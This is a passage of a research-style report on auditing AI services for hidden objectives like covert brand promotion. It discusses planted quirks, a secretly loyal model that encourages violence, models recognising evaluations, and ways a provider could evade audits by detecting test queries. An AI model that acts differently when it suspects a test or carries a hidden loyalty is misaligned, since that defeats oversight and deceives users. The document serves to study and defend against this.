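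Token probabilities seem to hold up better when ordinary text is mixed into the training data. *Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every ratio tested, up to two ordinary texts for each one about the subject. However, a provider's ordinary training data could outnumber its brand examples by thousands to one, far above the tested ratios.

### How the training method changes the result

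Mixing may also matter less than it first appeared, because a model trained on diluted data can show the behaviour less often, which by itself makes the behaviour harder to detect. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that, within each group, the models showed the quirk about equally often when a prompt called for it.

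Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When they were used to look for the quirk, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons, the quirk became substantially harder to find in two, became easier in two, and stayed about equally hard in four.

The training method mattered more. One method rebuilt part of a model's original chat training with the quirk already in the data, instead of adding the quirk afterwards. In addition, 96 student models were trained on the replies of models that already had a quirk.

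| How the model got its quirk | Activation oracles identified it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Original chat training that included the quirk | 10.8% |
| Training on another model's replies | 16.3% |
| Training on the replies of a DPO-trained model | 5.6% |

These results cast serious doubt on the optimistic figures above. A company that trains its own assistant can include a preference in the original training, and any provider can train one model on another's replies. Neither requires special skill in concealment. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that replies from a model that already has the quirk look more natural than purpose-made training texts, so a model trained on them has fewer odd patterns to learn.

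The study used models with only about a billion parameters and tested methods that read activations, not perplexity differencing, Diff Mining or contrastive decoding. It therefore doesn't show how often those three methods would find a preference for Italian food, the quirk most like a commercial one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that two models trained to have a hidden rule for recommending cars can follow it about equally often but differ greatly in general chat ability and in how easily the rule can be detected from their internal activity. Auditors should therefore test a method on models made in several different ways before relying on a negative result.

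Some providers will use cruder methods, though. A small company that fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand advertisements would be doing roughly what the researchers did, and these methods would have a good chance of exposing it. A hidden system prompt may be even easier to notice. When Szablewski and colleagues put a quirk into the prompt instead of the weights, it appeared in up to 12.5% of replies to unrelated questions, compared with at most 1% for the directly trained models. Larger models follow conditional instructions better and would probably leak less, but an auditor needs only a chat window to look for this leakage.

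## How an objective can escape the comparison

A comparison can reveal a hidden objective only if the objective affects the replies the auditor collects. The objective can escape if it acts only in circumstances the auditor never creates, or if the provider answers the auditor differently from everyone else. Auditors can address both problems, but doing so takes more queries and sometimes the provider's cooperation.

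### A loyalty with a narrow condition

Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied the first problem in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user with extreme views wanted to do something drastic that would help the politician, the models encouraged it, even if it involved violence. In all other conversations, the models were meant to behave like normal assistants.

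In 200 new conversations that met this condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the conversation was about the politician the model was loyal to but did not meet the condition, the loyalty appeared at most 1 time in 40. When an extreme user supported a different politician, it appeared at most 1 time in 100.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques. They asked direct questions about loyalty, wrote the start of the model's reply, wrote the start of its private notes, bypassed the chat format, and let the model write the user's messages as well as its own. They call all five techniques black-box, but an ordinary chat window allows only the direct questions. They repeated the audit at five levels of knowledge and manually checked every reply that an automated judge had flagged.

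| What the auditor knows | Detection rate, all techniques together | Best result for one technique on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| The politician | 3–6% | 17% |
| The politician and the condition | 5–17% | 33% |

Knowing only the condition did not help, probably because the condition includes wanting to help this particular politician. An auditor who knew the condition but not the politician's name could not pose as such a user.

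The zeros don't rule out a low detection rate, because each technique had only 30 replies per model and level, from ten prompts sampled three times each. By the rule of three, no detections in 30 replies is consistent with a true rate as high as about 10%. The best result with only the politician known, 17%, is 5 replies out of 30.

The loyalty was also less reliable outside Lamerton and Roger's own test conversations. They ran Petri, an automated agent that plays the user over many turns, and told it which politician and condition to test. In 20 conversations with each of the three trained models, the loyalty appeared 8, 10 and 8 times. In three other models, whose training data included much more ordinary conversation, it appeared in only 3 of 60 conversations. Some of the audits may therefore have failed because the loyalty seldom appears, which would also make it less harmful.

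This experiment also shows why an auditor needs a reference model. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 14 of 20 Petri conversations, compared with 8 for the trained version. An auditor who had tested only the trained model might have taken those 8 conversations as proof of the loyalty. The automated judge was also unreliable, since only 71 of the 106 replies it flagged in the audits with the five techniques showed the loyalty.

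### What the probabilities reveal

None of these audits compared the models' token probabilities, which would have revealed a change quickly. On ordinary conversations from WildChat, the KL divergence between the original 7-billion-parameter model and the loyal one was 0.0043 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural, as they are throughout the running example.) For a reply of 200 tokens, this adds up to

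200 × 0.0043 = 0.86 nats

or about a hundred times the 0.0083 for the shift from 30% to 36%. An auditor who could compute both models' probabilities for every reply would reach odds of 20 to 1 after about ln(20) / 0.86, or three to four replies on average. If the auditor wanted a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 99% chance of detection, the number would be roughly

n = (3.09 + 2.33)² / (2 × 0.86) ≈ 17

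where 3.09 and 2.33 are the bell-curve thresholds for those two error rates.

This estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The auditor has exact probabilities from both models, and the two run at the same numerical precision.
- The average per token, which Lamerton and Roger measured on recorded conversations, also holds for replies that the target writes.
- The divergence is about the same in both directions, because the published figure runs from the reference to the target and the auditor needs the opposite.
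- The log-ratios of whole replies roughly follow a bell curve.

Real services round numbers differently and may change settings, so an auditor should plan for tens of replies rather than four.

Even then, the auditor would learn only that someone had changed the model. The divergence of 0.0043 nats comes from ordinary conversations in which the loyalty plays no part, so it measures side effects of the training. A larger divergence also does not mean a more dangerous model. The three models with more ordinary conversation in their training data diverged from the original about five times as much as the loyal 7-billion-parameter model did, but they showed the loyalty slightly less often.

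### Varying the beneficiary and the circumstances

To find out what the change is for, the auditor must create the right circumstances and see who benefits. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of their 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real one. When the prompts included both the name and the condition, the five techniques drew out the loyalty in 18% of 50 replies for the real politician and 4–8% for the others. Chance could explain a gap between 18% and 8% in samples this small, but the real politician's Petri scores also differed from the others' on three of four measures.

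In a less selective version of the model, the loyalty also appeared in 19% of conversations in which extreme users supported other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the real beneficiary. The auditor should therefore include some substitutes that are quite different from the suspect, as with control topics.

An auditor who tested every combination of 50 possible beneficiaries and 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each, would need 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical and recommend starting with the most plausible threats.

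An auditor who already suspects brand A can look for the condition with fewer prompts by varying many circumstances at once. Suppose each prompt about running shoes describes a user with ten features, such as a small or large budget, a first or repeat purchase, and English or Spanish. If software picks one of the two values for each feature at random, any pair of values, such as a large budget and a first purchase, appears in about a quarter of the prompts.

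There are 180 such pairs and 20 single values, which makes 200 tests on the same replies. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 3.66 standard errors. If brand A rises from 30% to 36% only when two particular values coincide, the auditor needs

n = (3.66 + 0.84)² × 0.4404 / 0.06² ≈ 2,480

replies per model with that pair, or about 9,900 in all. Testing the 180 pairs separately at the same strictness would take 446,000. A condition that combines three values raises the total to about 24,000, because each triple appears in only an eighth of the prompts and there are many more of them to test. The method still fails if the condition depends on something the auditor did not vary, such as the date or an exact phrase.

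### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the finished models. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The method did not require telling the model the politician or the condition.

| Share of the training data that taught the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, conversations that taught the loyalty |
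|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These counts are small, but one real example is enough to start an investigation and might reveal both the beneficiary and the condition. At the lowest share, a sample of 100 should contain about three examples, so the screen probably missed two. An auditor with the whole dataset could screen more of it.

A commercial objective would be harder to find this way than encouragement of political violence, because a conversation that recommends a sensible running shoe would get a rating of 1. The auditor would have to count brand names across the dataset and compare the counts with those in similar data. Screening also depends on the provider handing over the complete data, and it can't find an objective that the provider added later with a hidden system prompt.

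### When the provider recognises the audit

The second problem arises even if the auditor asks the right questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertising library for fraudulent advertisements. Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators then found less fraud, without Meta having to filter it systematically.

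A language model provider could escape the comparison by answering suspected test queries without the hidden objective. Cai and colleagues point out that known benchmark questions are especially easy to recognise. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines companies that resell access to other companies' models. The auditor asks a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and can use the answers to estimate what share of requests the reseller sends to a different model. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. But it uses only five different questions, and Miao and colleagues warn that a reseller who recognises them could route them to the advertised model. The estimate would then be accurate only for the auditor's requests, not for those of other customers.

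The model itself may also recognise a test, without any filter from the provider. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which transcripts in a collection of 746 came from safety and capability tests and which came from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest model from each closed-source developer scored highest in its family.

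Suppose a provider uses a filter with an AUC of about 0.88 and switches the objective off for any message the filter marks as a test. Such a filter could mark 80% of the auditor's messages and 20% of everyone else's. The objective would still affect 80% of other users' messages but only 20% of the auditor's, so the shift the auditor measures would fall from 6 points to 1.2. Detecting it would take about 23,000 replies per model instead of 960.

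This calculation may be too pessimistic for a brand audit. Li and colleagues' transcripts include coding tasks and benchmark questions, which often look artificial, while a short question about shoes gives a filter much less evidence of a test. The calculation also shows that hiding the objective makes it reach fewer real users, because any user whose question is wrongly marked as a test gets an answer without it.

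### Making the queries look ordinary

The first remedy is to write prompts that resemble real ones. An auditor can mix draft prompts with genuine user messages, ask a language model to pick out the tests, and rewrite the ones it finds. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) automated a similar process for Petri in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. At each turn, the auditing model drafted several messages, a copy of the target criticised them, and the most realistic version went into the conversation. The researchers then asked the target model whether the audit transcript or a real conversation looked more realistic.

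| Target | Audit judged more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The figure would be 50% if the audits were indistinguishable from real use, so even the improved ones were easy to spot. These were long scenarios for which the auditing model had to invent documents and tool results, and single questions should be easier to disguise. Making the audits more realistic also made the conversations stray further from what they were meant to test.

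An auditor who suspects the provider should use another company's model as the critic instead of the target, because sending drafts to the target would show the provider the audit in advance.

Repeating prompts can also reveal an audit. Partly for this reason, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* sends each prompt to the target only once and takes its prompts from real conversations. Its developers have not tested it against a provider that knows the method. In the earlier worked example of a brand audit, sending each prompt once would have raised the cost from $182 to $816. Spreading the repeats over several accounts and days is a cheaper compromise.

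### Using the same service as everyone else

Auditors often query a model through its API because that is faster than typing into a chat window. But most users see the chat product, which can behave differently. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by sending the same benchmark questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Changing the API's system prompt, sampling and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap.

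A gap between the API and the chat product is a good reason to audit the chat product, because a difference of a few percentage points in how often each recommends brand A could hide the shift in the running example or create a false one. The gap isn't evidence of evasion, since there is no sign that these companies were trying to deceive anyone.

The study also shows how to run such an audit in practice. The researchers opened three to five accounts per provider, divided the trials among them, and started every question in a new chat with no browsing data from earlier sessions. They turned off memory and chat history and submitted matching questions to the API and the chat product within seconds of each other. To respect usage limits, they sent at most 150 queries in three hours. At that rate, an audit with 960 queries takes less than a day, but the 370,000 needed to detect an objective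 that acts on 1 prompt in 20 would take about ten months.

A provider could apply the objective only to people whose past conversations suggest that they spend a lot on sport. Fresh accounts would not reveal this because they have no past conversations. The auditor should therefore also use accounts with realistic histories, as the audit of ChatGPT's labelled advertisements did with its 91 simulated users. The auditor could also ask real users to donate their conversations, but would then have little control over the questions.

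### When only some of the traffic is affected

A provider might also apply the objective to a random share of replies, without trying to recognise the auditor. The auditor then receives the same mixture as everyone else, but the unaffected replies dilute the shift and make it harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that when a fifth of the replies came from a substitute model, the string test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate.

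A brand audit measures the average effect on users, so a diluted shift is still the right quantity to look for. But the average does not reveal how the provider produced it. Brand A reaches 36% if the provider raises every user's rate from 30% to 36%, and also if it raises a tenth of users to 90% and leaves the rest alone, because

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.36

The two cases may call for different responses, and the auditor can often tell them apart by comparing accounts. Suppose the auditor collects 20 replies about shoes from each of 48 accounts, spread among other questions. If the objective affects a tenth of accounts, about five of them will recommend brand A roughly 18 times out of 20, while the others will do so about 6 times. If every account had a true rate of 30%, the chance that any of the 48 would recommend brand A 14 or more times is about 1%. If the provider instead chooses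 randomly for each reply whether to apply the objective, all the accounts will look alike, and this comparison will not help.

### Hidden checks

An auditor who knows what some of the answers should be can plant check queries among the others. If a provider alters a share a of its answers and cannot recognise the checks, the chance that at least one of k checks catches an altered answer is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

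If 5% of answers are altered, the probability that 60 randomly chosen checks include at least one altered answer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many queries the service handles.

Godinot and colleagues add a term for checks that the provider recognises. If the provider alters m of n answers, and each check has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of detection becomes

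1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

With 5% of answers altered and 60 checks, the chance of detection falls to 91% if the provider recognises a fifth of the checks, and to 45% if it recognises four fifths. Disguising the checks is therefore worth considerable effort.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the checks by choosing them after the provider has answered. The auditor sends queries as an ordinary user, and the provider's software stores a tamper-proof record of each calculation. The auditor then reveals which queries were part of the audit, and the provider must prove that the promised model answered them. If the proof exposes only 1 altered answer in 100 and the provider alters 10% of answers, about 3,000 queries give a 95% chance of catching the provider. The records and proofs slow the service by about 1%.

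Guo and colleagues' method requires the provider's cooperation and assumes that the provider cannot recognise the auditor's queries while answering them. They designed it to catch companies that run a cheaper model than the one they promised. If the promised model already has the hidden objective in its weights, every proof will succeed.

### Hiding the questions among others

Godinot and colleagues' method is an oblivious audit, in which the provider answers far more questions than the auditor will read. They designed it for classifiers, programs that label each case, for example as a loan to grant or to refuse. The audit is meant to check whether two groups of people receive the positive label at similar rates.

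The audit has three steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider labels all of them and commits to the labels, so that it can't change them later.
2. The auditor picks a random subset and reads its labels by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the provider from seeing which entries the auditor reads.
3. The auditor computes the gap between the groups from this subset and uses check queries to look for altered labels.

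In an ordinary audit, the provider knows which cases the auditor will read and can alter just those. With 400 cases split evenly between two groups, changing two labels is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. If the provider doesn't know which cases will be read, it has to alter labels throughout the candidate set, and each extra change makes detection more likely.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for three datasets, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of the unfairness and recognised a fifth of the checks. In an audit of racial bias in predictions of reoffending, the provider would have to alter 156 labels instead of 39, and the chance of catching the provider with 50 checks rose from 68% to 90%. For a hate-speech dataset in which one group made up 8% of cases and the initial gap was tiny, that chance rose from 1.5% to only 2.8%.

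### How far this carries over to free text

The retrieval step should work for written replies, since the provider can store text as easily as labels. Godinot and colleagues measured a total retrieval time of about 0.03 seconds per query for a 128-mebibyte database, which could hold tens of thousands of replies. A whole reply contains more data than a label, but size is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

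The argument about altered answers also holds if the auditor reduces each reply to a yes-or-no score. Suppose brand A's true rate is 36% and the provider wants the audit to show 30%. If the provider knows which 1,000 replies the auditor will read, it has to change about 60 of them. If the auditor will read 1,000 of 10,000 replies and the provider doesn't know which, it has to change about 600, plus a few more to allow for sampling error.

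But a provider with a hidden system prompt could remove the prompt for all 10,000 candidate questions instead of changing replies one at a time. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still adjust its answers across the whole candidate set because it knows what the set contains. For a language model, this could take only one changed setting, so the auditor depends heavily on the checks.

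Comparing audit replies with public ones is a much weaker check for free text than for classifier labels. A classifier normally gives the same case the same label, so an auditor can submit a case through the public service and treat a different label as evidence of manipulation. A chat assistant can recommend brand A in one reply and brand B in the next without any manipulation. If both the audit replies and the public ones recommend brand A 30% of the time, a pair of replies to the same question will disagree about brand A in 42% of cases. If the public rate is 36% instead, they will disagree in 44.4%. One mismatch therefore isn't evidence of manipulation, and even hundreds would be hard to interpret. Factual questions with a single correct answer would make better checks, but a preference for one brand of shoe wouldn't change the answers.

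Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show how to allow for innocent mismatches. They compare answers from an official audit interface with answers from a source that the provider does not control, such as the public service. If an honest provider's answers match a share p of the time, and a dishonest one alters a share γ of them, the mismatch rate rises from 1 − p to

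γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

In their experiment, p was 94.2%. With 127 comparisons, an honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches on average, and 13 or more in fewer than 5% of audits. A provider that altered 10% of its answers would produce at least 13 about 94% of the time. The auditor has to estimate p independently, because a dishonest provider could understate it and pass off altered answers as ordinary noise.

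For brand recommendations, p is only 58% because honest replies disagree so often, so comparing rates works better than matching individual replies. The auditor sends the candidate questions to the public service through ordinary accounts and tests whether brand A appears more often there than in the committed answers. If the rates are 36% and 30%, the usual 960 replies from each source give 80% power. The auditor gives up looking for a single altered answer that proves manipulation, but needs no outside reference model, because the provider's committed answers serve as the reference. The auditor still has to rule out the harmless differences between interfaces that Wang, Baumann and colleagues found.

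### What no efficient test can find

These remedies all have a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to plant behaviour in a model so that no efficient test based only on queries can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this work to language models. Such behaviour depends on inputs that an auditor has practically no chance of finding. An objective meant to influence ordinary shoppers cannot depend on such inputs, because the shoppers would never type them either.

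## What a detected difference proves

Suppose an audit overcomes all these problems. The target recommends brand A in 36% of replies and the reference in 30%, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. The auditor still can't report that the provider secretly promotes brand A, because that accusation combines five claims and the test supports only one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can replies alone supply it? |
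|---|---|---|
| The outputs differ | A test with a known false-positive rate | Yes |
| They differ on the suspect topic and not on others | The same test on control topics | Yes |
| The difference favours one beneficiary | Counts for every rival brand | Yes |
| No disclosed policy or ordinary update explains it | Published policies, release notes, tests of each part of the service | Partly |
| Someone intended it | Instructions, contracts, training data, staff messages | No |

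Almost any change to a model raises the rate at which some brand appears in its outputs, whether or not anyone planned it, so a brand's gain is not evidence that someone intended it.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare a statistical test to a legal procedure. The null hypothesis works like a presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. In a brand audit, the presumption is only that the two models behave alike, so an auditor who overturns it has not yet shown that the provider did anything wrong.

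### Why outputs cannot locate the cause

A provider can inject an objective through the weights, a hidden prompt, retrieval or run-time changes to the token probabilities. Camargo proves that outputs alone cannot always distinguish between these routes. The proof compares altered weights with altered token probabilities:

1. Fix a prompt and the reply so far. Let P(w) be the reference's probability for the next token w, and Q(w) the target's. Assume that the target never produces a token to which the reference gives zero probability.
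2. Keep the reference's weights, but add ln[Q(w)/P(w)] to the score of every token at run time. If Q(w) is zero, block the token.
3. Adding a number to a score multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that number. The new probability is therefore P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w). These values already add up to one, so no rescaling is necessary.
4. Now take a second system whose weights produce Q directly and whose serving software changes nothing. Its outputs have exactly the same distribution.

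Repeating this at every position gives the two systems the same distribution over whole replies. Any test that uses only replies therefore has the same probability of each result on both systems.

In the running example, the provider could add ln(0.36/0.30) = 0.182 to brand A's score and ln(0.64/0.70) = −0.090 to the score of every other answer. Then

0.30 × exp(0.182) = 0.36

0.70 × exp(−0.090) = 0.64

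If a provider fine-tuned the model until it recommended brand A 36% of the time, the comparison would produce the same two numbers. Collecting a million more replies would make those numbers more precise but wouldn't show which method the provider used.

The assumption about zero probabilities excludes very little, because a language model gives every token some probability. A more serious limit is that the run-time rule in the proof may need a different correction for every token in every context. A real provider would probably use something simpler, such as a fixed bonus for one brand name. An auditor with both systems' token probabilities could notice that only the brand name had been boosted and reasonably suspect a run-time rule. The proof shows that outputs can't establish which explanation is correct, but it doesn't show that every explanation is equally likely. Camargo accepts that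 token probabilities, open weights or timing measurements can narrow the possibilities. His paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

The cause matters most when two companies are involved. If a host runs another developer's open model and adds a hidden prompt, the developer isn't responsible for the result. Camargo also points out that run-time settings can change while the model's name stays the same. A finding that "model X favours brand A" may therefore be wrong a month later, so an audit report should name the service, the settings and the dates.

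### Innocent explanations

Safety tuning can change which products a model recommends. A model trained to be careful about injuries might recommend brand A's running shoes because they are heavily cushioned. To check whether the cushioning or the brand matters, the auditor can give both models descriptions of two shoes, only one of them heavily cushioned, and attach brand A's name to each in turn. A model that prefers cushioning will recommend the cushioned shoe both times, rather than whichever shoe has brand A's name.

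Newer training data could also explain the difference. For example, brand A may have released a well-reviewed shoe after the reference's training data ended. To test this, the auditor can add the same recent reviews to both models' prompts. If the reference then also reaches 36%, the newer information is enough to explain the gap. Newer data should also have shifted competitors' models trained at about the same time as the target. If those models rose by 4 points over that period, only 2 of the target's 6 points remain unexplained.

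To test whether retrieval explains the difference, the auditor can copy the pages that the target cites into the reference's prompt. If the difference disappears, the pages explain it, but the auditor still doesn't know why the service fetched them. The provider may have taken money to rank them highly, or brand A may have published many promotional pages without the provider's knowledge.

A difference can also arise because a provider compressed the model to save money or, as Cai and colleagues mention, because a busy provider sent requests to a less loaded variant, perhaps one fine-tuned on different data. They trained classifiers to tell four models' replies from those of compressed copies, and the classifiers were 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing. Compression therefore seems to leave little trace in a model's general style. This result can't rule out an effect on one brand,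 though, because a rise in the brand's recommendation rate from 30% to 36% would allow at most 53% accuracy on single replies if the brand were the only clue. A better check is to compress the reference model and count how often it recommends the brand.

Regional law can also explain a difference. If brand B cannot legally sell a shoe in some country, an honest assistant will recommend brand A more often there. The auditor should send the prompts from several countries and check whether the difference appears only in some of them. But behaviour that the law explains can still be harmful. Camargo describes a hypothetical state that requires assistants to promote official views on certain topics. A provider that complied would not have chosen that objective, but it might still be hiding it from users.

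Arbabi and Kerschbaum's panel audit flagged DeepSeek's and Meta's own services, but they write that such differences may reflect legitimate organisational, legal or cultural constraints. They designed their method to reveal a provider's choices, not to judge them. They argue that a varied panel helps to separate a provider's policy from ordinary differences between models, because those differences also appear within the panel and raise the noise level. This is reasonable if the panel is large, but seven models give only a rough idea of how unusual an eighth is.

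Several innocent causes can also combine to produce a difference. Newer data might account for 3 points of a 6-point difference, retrieval for 2 and compression for 1. An auditor who dismissed each cause because it couldn't explain all 6 points alone would wrongly conclude that the provider had injected an objective.

### How much the checks are worth

A small p-value does nothing to exclude these innocent explanations. As with omnibus tests, most alarms have innocent causes when hidden objectives are rare. If 1% of providers secretly favour brand A, and an audit flags 80% of them and 10% of the others, only about 7% of flagged providers secretly favour the brand.

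Now suppose that a stricter test and the checks above leave only 0.5% of innocent providers under suspicion. Among 10,000 providers, the audit would then flag about 50 innocent ones and 80 guilty ones, so a flagged provider would be guilty about 62% of the time, which is still too low for a public accusation. The figures are invented, and the improvement depends on the checks not also clearing guilty providers. The example shows why an auditor who has found a convincing gap should usually spend the remaining budget on testing rival explanations instead of collecting more replies to the same prompts.

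### What opening the service would settle

With the provider's cooperation, an auditor can replace or remove one part of the service at a time and repeat the directed test. The results might look like this:

| Version of the service | Recommends brand A |
|---|---|
| As users get it | 36% |
| With the weights from before fine-tuning | 36% |
| Without the hidden system prompt | 31% |
| Without retrieval | 35% |
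| Without run-time changes to token probabilities | 36% |

In this invented case, the system prompt accounts for about 5 of the 6 points. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,400 replies from each version. Confirming that retrieval contributes the remaining point would take about 36,000, which is probably not worth doing.

Parts can also depend on each other. If the prompt tells the model to prefer whichever brand appears most often in the fetched pages, removing either the prompt or the pages will bring the rate back to 30%, so each will seem to account for the whole shift. The auditor should also start from a clean version and add the parts back, alone and in pairs.

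These experiments show where the shift comes from, but documents are needed to show that someone intended it. A system prompt that reads "prefer brand A" is strong evidence of intent. One that reads "prefer products with fast delivery" is harder to interpret, because the provider may have written it to benefit users or because brand A delivers fastest. A change log can show who approved the instruction and whether it was added on the day a sponsorship contract began. Training data can also provide evidence. In one case, screening training conversations revealed examples that taught a secret loyalty.

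Sometimes nobody intended the preference at first. A provider might train its model on which recommendations users click, and users might click on brand A more often because of its attractive logo. If the provider discovers this and keeps the preference because brand A pays a commission, the case is closer to deliberate promotion, even though nobody injected the preference. Only internal records could show when the provider found out.

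Documents are also imperfect evidence, because the provider may hand over a system prompt that differs from the one in use. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor can tie black-box evidence to the actual system more firmly than other evidence, so it is worth repeating the comparison on the public service even after a provider has opened its records.

### A signed record of what ran

Attestation is a way to check that the files an auditor reviewed are the ones the service runs. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can measure the software it runs. The process has four steps:

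1. The provider loads the model and its settings into the protected environment.
2. The environment computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The hardware signs the hashes and the time with a secret key that the provider cannot extract.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the reviewed files.

Camargo writes the signed record as

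R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

where H is the hash function, K is the signing key and t is the time. The four hashes cover the model's weights (θ), the run-time rules for changing its outputs (I), the sampling settings (S) and the serving code (C). This formula has no separate hash for the system prompt or the retrieval sources. A "deployment manifest" that he proposes later in the paper includes both. An auditor should insist on them, since a hidden prompt is one of the cheapest ways to inject an objective. Camargo also recommends a tamper-evident log of every change.

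Attestation can prove that a particular configuration ran, but not that the configuration is neutral, fair or legal, as Camargo acknowledges. If the developer trained a preference for brand A into the weights, the hash will still match. The auditor also can't learn a file's contents from its hash, so someone the auditor trusts has to read the prompt and examine the data.

The record also has to cover the replies that users get. Otherwise, a provider could run one attested machine for the auditor and a different system for everyone else. If the system retrieves pages from the live web, the service would also have to record which pages it used for each reply, because the pages change all the time and the provider can't sign them in advance.

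Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware promising but dependent on particular equipment and on providers' willingness to adopt it. Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. They don't require trusted hardware, but they add substantial computation for large models.

### The dispute over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. At the time, outside audits of leading models mostly relied on prompts and replies. Casper and colleagues argued that the space of possible prompts is too large to search, that a developer who knows the test can change the answers, and that auditors can't study components such as output filters separately. They asked for access to the weights and to "outside-the-box" information, such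 as training data, documentation and internal test results. They wrote that datasets and training details can help trace a risk to an intentional choice.

They also answered the objection that such access would leak trade secrets. A provider could let auditors test the weights remotely without copying them, or at a secure site. Nuclear inspection and financial auditing already use on-site visits or confidentiality rules.

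Later evidence supports part of their case. In the 2025 auditing game, only the team limited to queries failed. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues report in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that the three successful teams all found the few training documents that described the relevant flaws. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simple similarity search of the data could have replaced it. Access to the data may therefore have mattered more than access to the model's internals. Marks and colleagues also warn that the documents stated the key facts openly, which may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data. Lamerton and Roger also detected nothing with their query-based techniques until the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to.

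The main evidence on the other side comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, whose agents did best with tools that did not use the model's internal activity. Writing the start of a reply or bypassing the chat format helped only when another model generated many varied prompts. Without those prompts, success was 34.5–35.0%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat.

This result weakens the claim that auditors need a model's internals to find a hidden behaviour. It doesn't affect the argument about responsibility, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour themselves and tested only whether the agent could name it. Cen and Alur, who defend black-box access as the necessary minimum, agree that such access can't reveal a developer's intentions. The request for records and training data is therefore the strongest remaining part of the 2024 argument.

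### Rules on undisclosed promotion

The US Federal Trade Commission enforces the law against deceptive business conduct. Its endorsement guidance, as Camargo describes it, calls for disclosure when a commercial relationship could affect how consumers interpret a recommendation. The guidance seems to fit a paid preference for brand A well, but the payment is the important fact, and the model's replies provide no direct evidence of it.

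The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, deals more directly with hidden steering. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) warned that companies that distort outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives" could be deceiving consumers. The draft's wording is broader and, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, covers companies that "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclaimers.

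The FTC's proposed policy statement would change what an investigator has to prove. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* explains that intentional steering may be deceptive whatever the developer's motive. Evidence of a deliberate instruction could then be enough without evidence of payment. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* says that accidental errors generally do not raise the same concern and that a disclosure buried in the terms of service does not count. The comment period ended on 31 July, and there was no sign of a final version by early December 2026.

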